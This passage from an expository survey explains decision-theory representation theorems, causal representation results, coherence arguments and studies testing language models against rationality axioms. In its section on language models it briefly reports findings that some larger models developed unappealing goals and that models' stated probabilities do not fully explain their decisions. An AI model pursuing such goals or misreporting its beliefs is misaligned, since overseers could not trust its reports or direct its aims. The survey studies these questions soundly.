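Ann likes one act at least as much as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. Suppose her probability of rain is 0.35, and she assigns a utility of 1 to staying dry without an umbrella, 0.8 to staying dry with one, and 0 to getting wet. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.8 and leaving it at home has 0.65, so she takes it.

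If each outcome is assumed to have the same utility in every state, only one set of probabilities fits the ranking, and the utilities are unique apart from their zero point and unit, much as temperatures can be in Celsius or Fahrenheit. In the earlier coin example, winning is worth three times as much to Ann after heads, yet her bets can still satisfy all six axioms. The theorem would then give heads a probability of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7), or about 0.56, although she thinks it is 0.3.

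### Why Savage's output contains no causal structure

The businessman's reasoning would fail if buying the property affected who won the election. Suppose, similarly, that Ann is deciding whether to run a heater and takes the states to be "warm evening" and "cold evening". Running the heater costs money, so in either state she would be better off with it switched off. By the sure-thing principle, she should leave it off, which is bad advice if the heater makes evenings warm.

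To apply Savage's theory correctly, a modeller has to choose states that Ann's acts can't influence, such as whether the heater works. On a cold day, the acts then look like this:

| | Heater works | Heater is broken |
|---|---|---|
| Switch it on | Warm room, running cost | Cold room, running cost |
| Leave it off | Cold room | Cold room |

The entry "warm room" is a causal claim, and the modeller wrote it down before observing any of Ann's preferences. So the theorem can give Ann's probability that the heater works and her utility for a warm room, but it can't reveal that she believes working heaters warm rooms. If she thought only the sun warmed rooms, the table would misdescribe her options. In *Language-based Decisions* (2021), Adam Bjorndahl and Joseph Halpern raise the general concern that the states and outcomes in a model may not be the ones the person has in mind, whereas actions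 are closer to what an observer can see.

An observer can't find the causal structure in the probabilities either. *Von Neumann-Morgenstern and Savage Theorems for Causal Decision Making* (Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante, 2019) points out that a joint distribution over two variables can be factored in either direction. The probability of "heater on and room warm" equals the probability of "on" times the probability of "warm given on", and also the probability of "warm" times the probability of "on given warm". Neither formula shows which variable affects the other. Savage's theory also makes no formal reference to time, so it doesn't show which came first.

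A modeller could use states that describe the effects of actions, such as "the room would be warm with the heater on and cold with it off". Ann's probabilities for these states would express causal beliefs. But the modeller would again have supplied the list of possible effects, and Savage's axioms don't specify how the effects of different interventions should relate to each other.

### Preferences over interventions

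In *Subjective Causality*, Halpern and Piermont (2024) make interventions the objects of choice, so an observer can infer the equations as well. They divide the variables into two kinds. Exogenous variables, such as the weather, depend on factors outside the model, and nobody can intervene on them. Endogenous variables depend on other variables, and an agent can set them. A context is a complete setting of the exogenous variables.

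The simplest actions set one or more endogenous variables. An agent can also choose conditional actions, such as "if the day is cold, switch the heater on; otherwise do nothing". The condition refers to the situation before the action.

The published version, *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Making*, gives the example of a central bank that can set interest rates high or low. High rates keep inflation low but reduce employment if growth is weak. The bank gains 2 units of utility from high employment and loses 1 from high inflation. With strong growth, high rates have a utility of 2 and low rates 1. With weak growth, high rates have a utility of 0 and low rates 1. The bank therefore prefers high rates if it considers strong growth more likely than not. If it is uncertain about growth, it most prefers the conditional action of setting high rates if growth is strong and low rates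 if it is weak.

This example goes from a causal model to preferences. Halpern and Piermont's theorem goes in the other direction.

### Reading an equation from indifference

Suppose a day can be cold or mild, a heater can be on or off, and a room can be warm or cold. The heater is off unless someone switches it on. Ann values a warm room at 10 and running the heater at −2, but the observer doesn't know this.

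The observer offers Ann a choice between two actions for a cold day. One switches the heater on. The other switches it on and also warms the room by some independent means that requires nothing from her. Ann is indifferent, because she expects the heater to warm the room anyway. The observer then replaces the second action with one that switches the heater on but keeps the room cold, for example by opening every window, and Ann objects. Her two responses show that she believes the heater warms the room when it is on.

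The observer repeats the test for each combination of weather and heater. The table gives the utilities behind Ann's responses:

| Day | Heater set to | Heater alone | Also make the room warm | Also make the room cold | Room Ann expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | On | 8 | 8 | −2 | Warm |
| Cold | Off | 0 | 10 | 0 | Cold |
| Mild | On | 8 | 8 | −2 | Warm |
| Mild | Off | 10 | 10 | 0 | Warm |

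In each row, Ann is indifferent to exactly one addition, the result she already expects. The four rows give the equation in which the room is warm if the heater is on or the day is mild.

The same method shows which way the causal arrow points. If someone directly makes the room warm or cold, Ann is indifferent to also setting the heater to "off" but dislikes setting it to "on", which would leave her 2 worse off for no benefit. She therefore expects the heater to stay off whatever happens to the room, so in her model the heater affects the room and not the other way round.

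### The five axioms and the theorem

Halpern and Piermont assume that Ann can rank all the actions. They then require five further conditions:

- Cancellation: if two lists of actions lead to the same interventions in every situation, apart from their order, Ann can't prefer one list to the other item by item. For example, suppose she likes "on only on cold days" at least as much as "always on". She must then like "always off" at least as much as "on only on mild days". Both comparisons depend only on whether she wants the heater on when it is mild.
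- Model uniqueness: for any given weather, Ann has no doubt about what the heater and the room will be like if nobody intervenes. She doesn't care what someone promises to do on a cold day that begins with the heater already on, because she is sure there will be no such day.
- Definiteness: after any intervention, every other variable has at least one value that Ann is indifferent to adding.
- Centeredness: setting variables to the values they already have changes nothing else. If someone switches off a heater that is already off on a cold day, Ann still expects a cold room.
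- Recursivity: influence never runs in a circle. If the heater affects the room, the room can't affect the heater, even through other variables. To describe a thermostat that reacts to the room it heats, a modeller needs separate variables for the temperature at different times.

The cancellation axiom replaces several of Savage's axioms and yields an expected-utility formula with no causal structure. The four axioms besides cancellation ensure that the formula fits a causal model.

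According to the theorem, preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a causal model without loops, a probability for each context and a utility for each complete setting of the variables, such that Ann ranks actions by:

value of an action = Σ P(context) × u(values of all variables after the action in that context)

Halpern and Piermont build the model using an idea from the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. "If the heater were on, the room would be warm" is true if the room is warm in the closest possible world where the heater is on. The proof uses Ann's indifferences to rank complete settings of the variables by how close they are to the actual one. It then shows that she is indifferent between switching the heater on and setting every variable to its value in the closest world where the heater is on. An earlier theorem by Bjorndahl and Halpern turns such a ranking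 into probabilities and utilities. Finally, Halpern and Piermont convert the ranking into equations, starting with the variables that no other endogenous variable affects.

The axioms guarantee that a causal model exists, but a small change to the example shows that an agent can have such a model without satisfying them. Suppose running the heater is free, so Ann values it only as a way to warm the room. On a cold day, she isn't indifferent to switching it on, but once someone has made the room warm, she is. Halpern and Piermont's definition counts the room as affecting the heater whenever setting the room changes which heater settings leave Ann indifferent. The heater also affects the room, so the two form a loop and violate recursivity, even though Ann maximises expected utility with a causal model that has no loops. An observer who finds that an agent violates the axioms therefore can't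 conclude that the agent has no such model.

### What makes the causal model unique

Suppose the heater has an indicator light that Ann doesn't care about. She is indifferent between setting it to "on" and "off" after any other intervention. A model in which the heater controls the light then fits her preferences as well as one in which the light never comes on.

Strong definiteness rules this out by requiring exactly one value, rather than at least one, that Ann is indifferent to adding. With this axiom, only one causal model fits her preferences, at least for contexts she considers possible. If she is certain that no day will be mild, we can't infer from her preferences what she expects on mild days.

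This condition is hard to meet because it also applies when an action has already set every other variable. Changing the remaining variable then matters to Ann only if she cares about it for its own sake, and most people don't care about heaters or interest rates that way. Halpern and Piermont state that strong definiteness is necessary as well as sufficient for uniqueness, but the free heater is a counterexample. Ann is indifferent to its setting once the room is warm, yet only one model without loops fits all her preferences.

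The probabilities are not unique, even when the equations are. Suppose Ann considers cold and mild days equally likely. An observer could instead assign cold days a probability of 0.8, multiply all her utilities on cold days by 0.625, and multiply those on mild days by 2.5. The products of probability and utility stay the same, so her ranking does too. The observer therefore can't tell from the ranking whether Ann expects a lot of cold days or cares more about comfort when it is cold. Savage's formula excludes such trade-offs by giving each outcome the same utility in every state, but Halpern and Piermont allow utility to depend on all the variables, including the weather. Similarly, an observer can infer the central bank's beliefs about growth from its choice only if they already know its utilities.

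The theorem also covers only single decisions. Halpern and Piermont leave for future work plans with several steps, where one intervention may depend on the results of another.

### Schenone's causes as changes in betting

In *Causality*, Schenone (2017) keeps Savage's bets but has the decision-maker first choose a policy, which sets some variables and leaves the rest to nature. The decision-maker then bets money on the variables the policy did not set.

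In Schenone's main example, a researcher, Alex, studies how ability and education affect the lifetime earnings of Mr Kane. Alex might bet that Kane will earn over $100,000 a year after learning that he chose to go to college. That bet could reflect a belief that able people tend to go to college, but this belief would be irrelevant if someone had forced Kane to attend. In Alex's view, education causes earnings if Alex would hold different beliefs about earnings under two policies that set ability at the same level but education at different levels.

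Schenone defines causality using interventions, and conditional independence enters through the graph. Halpern and Piermont instead describe the approach as a statistical one that defines causality as a lack of conditional independence. Two variables are conditionally independent if, once a third is known, learning one provides no information about the other. The independence facts alone don't settle the direction of causation. If education and earnings are independent given ability, ability might affect both, or education might affect ability, which then affects earnings. Schenone's axioms connect causation to conditional independence by requiring, roughly, that a variable's direct causes are the closest sources of information about it. One theorem shows that a single graph then fits both the decision-maker's causal judgements and the independence facts. Another gives the additional axiom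 needed to calculate causal effects from correlations alone.

An observer would compare Ann's bets on a warm room when a policy switches the heater on and when it switches the heater off, in the same weather. If the odds she accepts change, the graph has an arrow from heater to room. This works even if Ann thinks the heater warms the room only 70% of the time. It also works for the indicator light, because she can win money by betting on the light even if she doesn't care about the light itself. The result is a graph with probabilities rather than a set of equations. To build it, the observer needs her bets under every policy. Schenone offers the axioms as standards for statistical models and isn't concerned with whether people follow them.

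### Beliefs from accepted contracts

A reinforcement learning system comes with rewards, so an observer may need to infer only its beliefs. Sunehag and Hutter consider a decision-maker that receives contracts, each of which lists a positive or negative reward for every possible event. It has to accept or reject each contract, or regard both as fine. They call it rational if it meets four conditions:

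1. It has a verdict on every contract.
2. A contract is acceptable exactly when the reverse contract, with gains and losses swapped, is rejectable.
3. Adding acceptable contracts together, or scaling them up or down, gives another acceptable contract.
4. It accepts any contract that can't lose and never accepts one that is certain to lose.

Suppose a program accepts a contract that pays 7 if it rains and costs 3 if it doesn't, but rejects one that pays 6 and costs 4. If p is the probability the program assigns to rain, accepting the first contract means that 7p − 3(1 − p) is at least zero, so p is at least 0.3. Rejecting the second means that p is at most 0.4. Ann's lottery tickets gave the same limits.

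Sunehag and Hutter prove geometrically that the four conditions determine a single set of probabilities. With two possible events, each contract is a point on a plane, and a straight line through the origin separates the acceptable contracts from the others. The slope of the line gives the probabilities. With more events, the line becomes a flat surface in a higher dimension. Sunehag and Hutter don't need Savage's infinite set of states, because the rewards already provide a numerical scale.

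The argument also applies when actions affect events. A choice between switching a heater on and leaving it off becomes a choice between two environments, each with its own contract. Consistent choices imply one set of probabilities for what happens after "on" and another for "off". A plan with several steps counts as one choice of policy, so the result extends to predictions about sequences of actions and observations.

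These predictions make up a world model, but it lacks causal relations among the variables. The model might include a 90% chance of a warm room after "on" without showing whether the heater works by warming the air or the floor. The argument also depends on the decision-maker having a view on every possible reward scheme. Sunehag and Hutter note that someone choosing between two equally good and equally expensive pizza companies only needs to believe that one is on time more often. A robot built for a single task may likewise not need precise probabilities.

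### Agents who doubt or revise their causal model

Halpern and Piermont's theorem describes an agent who knows how things work and is unsure only about the context. Suppose Ann instead thinks there is a 70% chance that the heater works. On a cold day, switching it on is worth 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5 to her. Making the room warm as well would raise this to 8, and making it cold would lower it to −2. She isn't indifferent to either addition, so she violates definiteness.

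Halpern and Piermont suggest treating such doubts as uncertainty about an extra exogenous variable. For Ann, this variable would be 1 if the heater works and 0 if it doesn't. She is then certain of the equations and uncertain only about the variable's value, which determines which of them apply. But the observer has to offer her actions that depend on whether the heater works, and the method doesn't suit problems where the variables are fixed in advance. Halpern and Piermont conjecture that dropping model uniqueness would allow for uncertainty about the model. That wouldn't be enough for Ann, because her doubts conflict with definiteness.

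Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues allow for such doubts from the start. Their decision-maker assigns a probability to each causal model in a family and chooses the action with the highest expected utility across them. In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) go further and ask how an agent's causal beliefs change as it sees the results of its own actions.

In this framework, an agent chooses both an intervention and which variables to observe afterwards. It uses each observation to rule out models that couldn't have produced it and to update the probabilities of the rest. If no model the agent believed in can explain what happened, it switches to a fallback set of beliefs. The agent also values information that could improve later choices.

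The first example is a colonial governor in India who is deciding whether to offer a bounty for dead cobras. He expects hunting to eliminate the snakes and doesn't consider that people might breed them. In his model, the bounty has a utility of −1 and doing nothing has −2, so he introduces the bounty. Breeding then increases the number of snakes, and the actual utility is −5. He can't explain this with his model, so he revises it and withdraws the bounty.

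In the second example, a tribe performs a ritual before every sunrise because its members believe the sun wouldn't rise without it. They expect a utility of 9 with the ritual and 0 without it. The sun rises every day, as their model predicts, so they never learn that it would rise anyway. Halpern and colleagues call this a steady state, because the best action given the agent's beliefs never produces evidence that changes those beliefs.

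An observer who inferred a causal model from the tribe's preferences would find an equation linking the ritual to the sunrise. The equation would correctly describe what the tribe believes, but it would be wrong about the sun. The axioms require preferences to be consistent but don't require beliefs to be accurate, so recovering the true environment takes a further assumption, such as low regret.

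Halpern and colleagues also consider agents who suspect that their models are incomplete. Such an agent assigns each action some chance of producing an outcome that none of its current models could explain, and guesses how valuable that discovery would be. The agent then has reason to try an apparently pointless action mainly when its familiar options are poor.

If the environment is deterministic and the agent's fallback beliefs can eventually reach the true model, the agent always settles into a steady state, though it may still hold false beliefs. If the environment involves chance, the agent may never settle. In the last example, an agent repeatedly chooses between left and right. It is sure that one option succeeds 75% of the time and the other 50%, but it doesn't know which is which. Both actually succeed 50% of the time.

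Suppose the agent thinks the right-hand option is better and keeps choosing it. A success is one and a half times as likely if she is correct, but a failure is twice as likely if she is wrong, so one of each lowers her odds that the right-hand option is better by a quarter. She eventually switches to the left-hand option, where the same thing happens, and she keeps switching forever. Halpern and colleagues describe the 2024 theorem as showing that an observer can elicit an agent's current beliefs and utility from behaviour. This overstates the theorem, which does not determine the probabilities. Even a perfect method would give different answers for this agent at different times, and it would have to finish before she changed her mind.

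## Whether a representation theorem shows anything inside the agent

A representation theorem shows that an agent chooses exactly as someone with certain probabilities and utilities would. It doesn't follow that the agent has those probabilities and utilities. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that a bank machine isn't a human teller with a tireless work ethic, even though we could describe it as one.

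To get from Ann's preferences to her beliefs, an observer has to establish three things:

1. Ann's preferences satisfy the axioms.
2. Only one set of probabilities, combined with a utility function, makes her preferences maximise expected utility.
3. Those probabilities and utilities describe what Ann actually believes and wants.

The theorem leads from step 1 to step 2. Step 3 requires a further premise, which Meacham and Weisberg call Representation Accuracy. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, likewise finds that the theorems do not show that the probabilities they produce match anyone's degrees of belief.

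### Can beliefs and choices come apart?

Meacham and Weisberg imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler in danger and is confident that a certain plan would endanger her, yet he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. An observer who applied the theorem to his preferences would get the same probabilities and utilities as before the blow, which no longer match his beliefs and desires.

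Meacham and Weisberg argue that calling such a mind impossible assumes a link between belief and choice that the theorem doesn't supply, and they ask what could justify that link.

If expected utility theory is a claim about human psychology, the evidence is against it. Many people would drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer, although both trips save $10. An observer could rescue the theory by adding a taste for proportionally large bargains. But if the observer adds a new taste to explain every odd choice, utility is just whatever part of a choice the beliefs don't explain. Saying that the theory is approximately true isn't enough either, because rivals such as prospect theory predict human choices better. A more cautious version says only that the theorem would describe people correctly if they satisfied the axioms.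 No known person does, so there is no evidence either way.

The link might instead be a definition, with "degree of belief" meaning the number the theorem produces. This makes step 3 true, but people who violate the axioms then have no degrees of belief. The definition also makes the advice to maximise expected utility pointless, because everyone with degrees of belief would already be following it.

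Functionalists have a better reply, in the spirit of Dennett. They hold that beliefs are whatever states best make sense of what a system does, so the probabilities have nothing further to match. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, a draft on the philosopher Edward Elliott's website, describes a strict version of this view, constructivism, which holds that probabilities only describe patterns in preferences. It quotes the philosopher Patrick Maher, who called them "essentially a device for interpreting a person's preferences". A constructivist would say Holmes's beliefs never changed, because his choices didn't.

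Meacham and Weisberg object that beliefs are connected to much more than choice, including fear, anger, memory and perception. For example, many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would rather leave the room than brush one off their desk. A functionalist can accept this and say that beliefs have to make sense of all these connections together. This view is more plausible than constructivism, but it means Ann's ranking of acts is only part of the evidence about her beliefs.

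### Degrees of belief that aren't probabilities

Even an observer who considers only choices has several descriptions to pick from. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, showed that preferences that fit a set of probabilities also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. In the earlier umbrella example, Ann's probability of rain was 0.35. Suppose we replace each of her probabilities, p, with a score of 9p + 1:

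| | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.35 | 4.15 |
| Dry | 0.65 | 6.85 |
| Rain or dry | 1 | 10 |

The scores for rain and dry add up to 11, but the score for "rain or dry" is 10, so they can't be probabilities. To compensate, we change the decision rule to subtract 1 from each score before multiplying by the utility. Taking the umbrella has a utility of 0.8 whatever the weather, which gives 9 × 0.8 = 7.2. Leaving it at home has a utility of 1 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains, which gives 5.85 × 1 = 5.85. These totals are nine times the expected utilities of 0.8 and 0.65. The same is true of every act, so the new rule always ranks Ann's options in the same order as the old one.

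Zynda responded by treating as real only what all the fitting descriptions share. Later philosophers have usually taken this to mean that only the order of Ann's beliefs is real. On that reading, Ann thinks dry weather is more likely than rain, but there is no fact about how much more likely. Meacham and Weisberg object that this treats too little as real. People don't need to think about whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but they might hesitate between betting that Bush is an alien and betting that Dick Cheney is. The natural explanation is that the gap between their degrees of belief is huge in the first case and tiny in the second.

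*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* offers a way to keep the gaps. We normally measure length on a scale where joining two rods adds their numbers, but we could use one where joining them multiplies the numbers. We would have to rewrite the laws of physics, but the rods would be the same. Zynda's scores work in the same way. A single formula turns every probability into a score and back, Ann's utilities stay the same, and the decision rule changes to fit. On this account, the two descriptions attribute the same state of mind to Ann in different units. If the scores were the only rival to probabilities, an observer could use whichever was more convenient.

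### The same choices from different beliefs

A more serious rival changes the utilities as well as the probabilities, as in the earlier trade-off between cold and mild days. Suppose Ann and Beth are each deciding whether to sell umbrellas or ice cream tomorrow. Ann thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely, while Beth thinks the chance of rain is 0.8. Beth's utilities are Ann's multiplied by 0.625 if it rains and by 2.5 if it stays dry.

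| | Ann | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrellas, if it rains | 0.5 × 12 = 6 | 0.8 × 7.5 = 6 |
| Umbrellas, if it stays dry | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 0.2 × 5 = 1 |
| **Expected utility of umbrellas** | **7** | **7** |
| Ice cream, if it rains | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 0.8 × 2.5 = 2 |
| Ice cream, if it stays dry | 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 | 0.2 × 22.5 = 4.5 |
| **Expected utility of ice cream** | **6.5** | **6.5** |

As before, the multipliers cancel the difference in probabilities, so Ann and Beth rank every possible act in the same order. Savage's theorem assumes that an outcome has the same utility in every state, so it assigns both of them a 0.5 probability of rain, which is correct only for Ann.

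Ann and Beth also make the same choices after receiving new evidence. Suppose they both hear a forecast that is twice as likely before a wet day as before a dry one. By Bayes' rule, Ann's probability of rain rises to 2/3 and Beth's to 8/9. Each of Beth's expected utilities is now five sixths of Ann's, so they rank their options in the same order.

Zynda's scores are only a change of units, but no formula can translate Ann's utilities into Beth's, because an outcome that has one utility for Ann has two for Beth, depending on the weather. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* concludes that the two descriptions represent different psychologies. A constructivist has to deny this. But if it rains on half of all days, Ann is right about the weather and Beth is wrong, which seems a real difference even though it never affects what they sell. An observer needs evidence besides their choices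 to detect it, such as how likely they say rain is or their brain activity.

### Random policies and missing rankings

Richens and colleagues raise a different worry, that a description can fit a system that has learned nothing, such as the earlier coin-flipping heating controller.

Savage's full set of axioms is harder to satisfy than this example suggests. If the observer offered the coin-flipping controller every possible pair of acts, the controller would flip a coin each time. An observer who took this for indifference would conclude that the controller doesn't prefer any outcome to any other. That violates the nontriviality axiom, so the observer couldn't use the theorem to assign the controller any probabilities.

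However, an observer of behaviour rarely has a full ranking. Richens and colleagues note that Savage's theorem requires an order over all acts, while a policy reveals only the most preferred one. The 81 acts in the earlier example make 3,240 pairs. Seeing which act the agent picks settles at most 80 of them. The observer can rank the remaining pairs, at least 3,160, to suit almost any beliefs.

Richens and colleagues suggest a way to recover subjective beliefs from a policy without a full ranking. They assume that the agent has a world model and that its plans are, according to that model, nearly as likely to succeed as the best ones. An observer can then calculate approximately what the model contains from the agent's choices across many goals. These assumptions allow for some planning mistakes and are much weaker than Savage's. But because the method assumes that the agent has a world model,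 it can't show that one exists.

### Money pumps

If advanced AI systems came under pressure to satisfy the axioms, representation theorems would at least apply to them. The usual argument for such pressure is that inconsistent agents lose things they value. Suppose Ann prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap she likes. A trader can use her as a "money pump" by taking her from tea to cocoa to coffee and back to tea, which leaves her three pence poorer with the same drink. People who worry about AI risk have often cited "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is open to such losses.

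Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, reviewed the theorems cited for the claim that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid avoidable losses, and found that none of them proves it. Savage's theorem isn't about losses. The Dutch book theorem shows that someone whose degrees of belief aren't probabilities will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose, but it doesn't restrict preferences. The complete class theorem connects avoiding losses with maximising expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive and complete.

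Completeness means that, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. Thornley argues that an agent could instead have a preferential gap. For example, someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it, so if the dollar makes no difference, they have a gap. An agent with gaps can't be an expected-utility maximiser, because a utility function gives every option a number and any two numbers can be compared.

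Preference gaps also allow a money pump. The agent starts with the egg and a dollar, and swaps them for the album, which it doesn't consider worse. Then it swaps the album for the egg alone, which it also doesn't consider worse, and has lost a dollar for nothing. But its preferences didn't require either swap, and Thornley describes a policy that prevents the loss, which is never to choose anything worse than an option already turned down. Under this policy, an agent that has given up the egg and the dollar keeps the album.

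Thornley also shows that this policy never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which trades are coming, and can plan ahead. Suppose the agent has turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. B is worse than A, so the policy rules it out and the agent must take C. This would go against the agent's preferences only if C were worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, and the agent would have taken A because it would have foreseen that both remaining options were worse.

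Critics reply that Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem is too narrow. A looser definition would include any proof that avoiding a certain kind of loss requires a certain kind of consistency, such as the Dutch book theorem. They also point out that Thornley's agent needs foresight and a special rule to avoid losses. Both points are fair, but neither proves that an agent has to maximise expected utility to avoid losses.

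Agents that follow Thornley's policy are also harder to interpret. After giving up the egg and the dollar, the agent will always keep the album when someone offers it the egg alone. Without that history, it might choose either. An observer who saw only the later choices could conclude that the agent prefers the album to the egg, when it has a preferential gap between them.

### Does consistency imply a goal?

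An agent that maximises expected utility still might not have a goal in any interesting sense. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that if utilities can apply to entire histories of the world, any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises a utility function that ranks histories with exactly those twitches highest. Armstrong and Mindermann used the same construction to describe a person as valuing exactly the actions that person takes.

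Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disagrees with Shah. Grace defines goal-directed behaviour as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely, and argues that coherence arguments do imply a pressure towards it. This is plausible for an agent that already cares about outcomes in the world. If it pays to swap drinks in a circle, it loses money it could have spent on something it wants. It therefore has a reason to change, and a developer who wants it to be useful has a reason to change it. The twitching robot has no such reason to change, because it loses nothing it wants.

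Whether consistency rules anything out depends on what utilities can apply to. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, johnswentworth (2024) considers an agent whose actions completely determine what happens next, and which values only the state of the world at some final time. Suppose a robot can reach either the kitchen or the hall from wherever it starts, and it finishes in the kitchen when it starts upstairs and in the hall when it starts downstairs. If only the final room matters to it, it must be indifferent between the rooms, but if entire histories matter, it might strongly prefer to do exactly this. An observer therefore has to restrict the candidate goals before inferring one from consistent behaviour, as MacDermott and colleagues do when they exclude a system's own actions.

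### Testing language models against the axioms

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, gave language models questionnaires based on four axioms: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, which is similar to the sure-thing principle. An agent that satisfies all four maximises expected utility when it knows the probabilities. Each model's score was the proportion of its decisions that satisfied the axioms. Across model families and sizes, models that wrote out their reasoning before answering scored consistently higher than models that answered directly, which often failed even basic requirements.

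Tak and colleagues then studied one small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, in more detail. It chose between a sure amount of money and a gamble, such as $5 for certain or a 10% chance of $100, which pays $10 on average. The model switched sharply from the sure amount to the gamble at about the point where the gamble's average payout became larger. Its choices implied a nearly linear utility for money and almost no distortion of the stated probabilities. These choices fit expected utility very well, but the model may simply be multiplying the probabilities and payouts in its prompt.

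When the prompt told Qwen3 to feel fear, it almost never gambled. A curve fitted to these choices implied that the model treated even high probabilities as low. But in the paper's example of the model's reasoning, it calculates that gambling pays more on average, then declines because the user wants it to show fear. If that reasoning explains the choice, the model acted against its own estimate of the odds, and the fitted probabilities don't describe what it believes. Tak and colleagues also induced fear by altering the model's internal activations, which changed its choices less. Both methods made its choices satisfy the axioms slightly less often, and stronger versions had a larger effect.

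Qwen3's choices were less consistent with Savage's theory when the probabilities weren't given. It usually chose a gamble with a known 50% chance of winning over an otherwise identical one with unknown odds. If a model does this whichever colour of ball wins, its choices imply that each of the two colours in the unknown mix is less than 50% likely. As in Ellsberg's urn, no probabilities fit these choices, because one of the colours has to come up.

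Economists have a separate test of whether choices are consistent, based on purchases. Suppose apples cost 1 and bananas cost 2 on Monday, and the prices are reversed on Tuesday. Ann has 10 to spend each day. She buys two apples and four bananas on Monday, and four apples and two bananas on Tuesday. Either day's basket would have cost only 8 on the other day. She therefore chose each basket over the other when the other was cheaper, so no sensible utility function fits both choices. The contradiction disappears if we count an alternative basket as affordable only when it costs less than 80% of her budget, so her consistency index is 0.8. A perfectly consistent shopper scores 1.

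*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes several such tests. In 2023, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide in four areas: risk, time, social preferences and food. Its average index was above 0.997 in each area, higher than for human subjects in similar experiments. But the tests had only two goods and a limited number of budgets, so there were few chances for inconsistent choices. In 2025, Wen found that giving models a persona, such as a biotechnology expert or an economist, made their choices substantially less consistent.

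Andrews's survey also covers results on broader values. Mazeika and colleagues reported in 2025 that larger models largely satisfy the expected-utility axioms, and that some have developed unappealing goals. In 2026, stress tests by Ajayi and colleagues found substantial remaining inconsistency, and Andrews considers the strength of the earlier finding contested. A model may also rank outcomes consistently without acting on those rankings. In Zhou and Ackerman's essay competitions, models did no better work for outcomes they ranked highly than for those they ranked low.

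Asking models for their probabilities might distinguish Ann from Beth, but Yamin and colleagues found in 2026 that the probabilities language models reported didn't fully explain their decisions. The reports may be inaccurate, or other things may affect the decisions, and this result alone doesn't show which.

Some evidence suggests that training for success makes models more consistent. In 2025, Chandak and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to forecast events. Afterwards, its forecasts of related events contradicted each other less, even though the training didn't reward consistency. Paleka and colleagues found that forecasters with more consistent predictions tend to be more accurate. These results support a pressure towards consistent probabilities, but they don't show that models will develop complete preferences.

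### Training for consistency

Andrews proposes measuring inconsistency directly and penalising it during training. A developer would generate artificial choices, record a model's responses and calculate a penalty, without needing to know any correct answers. The penalty is zero whenever some set of probabilities, some utility function, or both would explain the responses.

For probabilities, the penalty is the largest profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model, divided by the total stakes. Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.6 and dry weather 0.5. A trader sells it a ticket that pays $1 if it rains for 60 cents, and a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry for 50 cents. The trader collects $1.10 and pays out $1 whatever happens. The profit is 10 cents on total stakes of $2, so the penalty is 0.05. For choices among goods, the penalty is 1 minus the consistency index,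 which would be 0.2 for Ann's shopping.

A third penalty tests beliefs and preferences together. The model divides money among claims that each pay out in a different state, such as rain or dry weather, and repeats this at different prices. The penalty is zero if one set of probabilities and one utility function for money, in which each extra dollar is worth no more than the last, explain all its choices. Federico Echenique and Kota Saito proved in 2015 exactly which choices meet this condition. Andrews knows of no study that has tested the condition on a language model.

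Because these theorems hold in both directions, a model with no penalty has passed every test of that kind of rationality that its responses allow. Andrews stresses that such a model's goals could still be terrible and its beliefs wrong. For example, a model that forecast rain with probability 0.9 and dry weather with probability 0.1 every day in a desert would have no penalty.

Andrews also recommends assigning the model a fixed role, such as a weather forecaster, for each batch of questions, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree. A developer could then train a model to be consistent within each role while its probabilities differed between roles. The penalties would all be zero, but the developer still wouldn't know which probabilities, if any, were the model's own.

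## How low regret across changed environments yields a causal model

A model that forecasts rain every day in a desert can be internally consistent, but an agent that bets on its forecasts will lose money. An agent that keeps doing well when its environment changes seems to need accurate information about how that environment works. Researchers have been trying to turn this idea into a theorem for more than 50 years.

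### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed to prove that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic to the system it regulates, meaning that their structures match. In their set-up, as *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* describes it, a regulator receives an input from a system and takes an action, and the action and the system together produce an output. For a heating controller, the input is the morning temperature and the output is the evening temperature. The regulator is good if it makes the output predictable.

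Conant and Ashby proved less than they claimed. Suppose that on 14-degree mornings a controller sometimes picks a setting that leads to 19 degrees in the evening and sometimes one that leads to 20. It would make evenings more predictable by always picking the setting that leads to whichever of the two temperatures is already more common. If two settings lead to the same temperature, choosing between them at random is a needless complication. So the best and simplest controller always picks the same setting for a given morning temperature. Its action is a function of the system's state, and Conant and Ashby count that function as a model.

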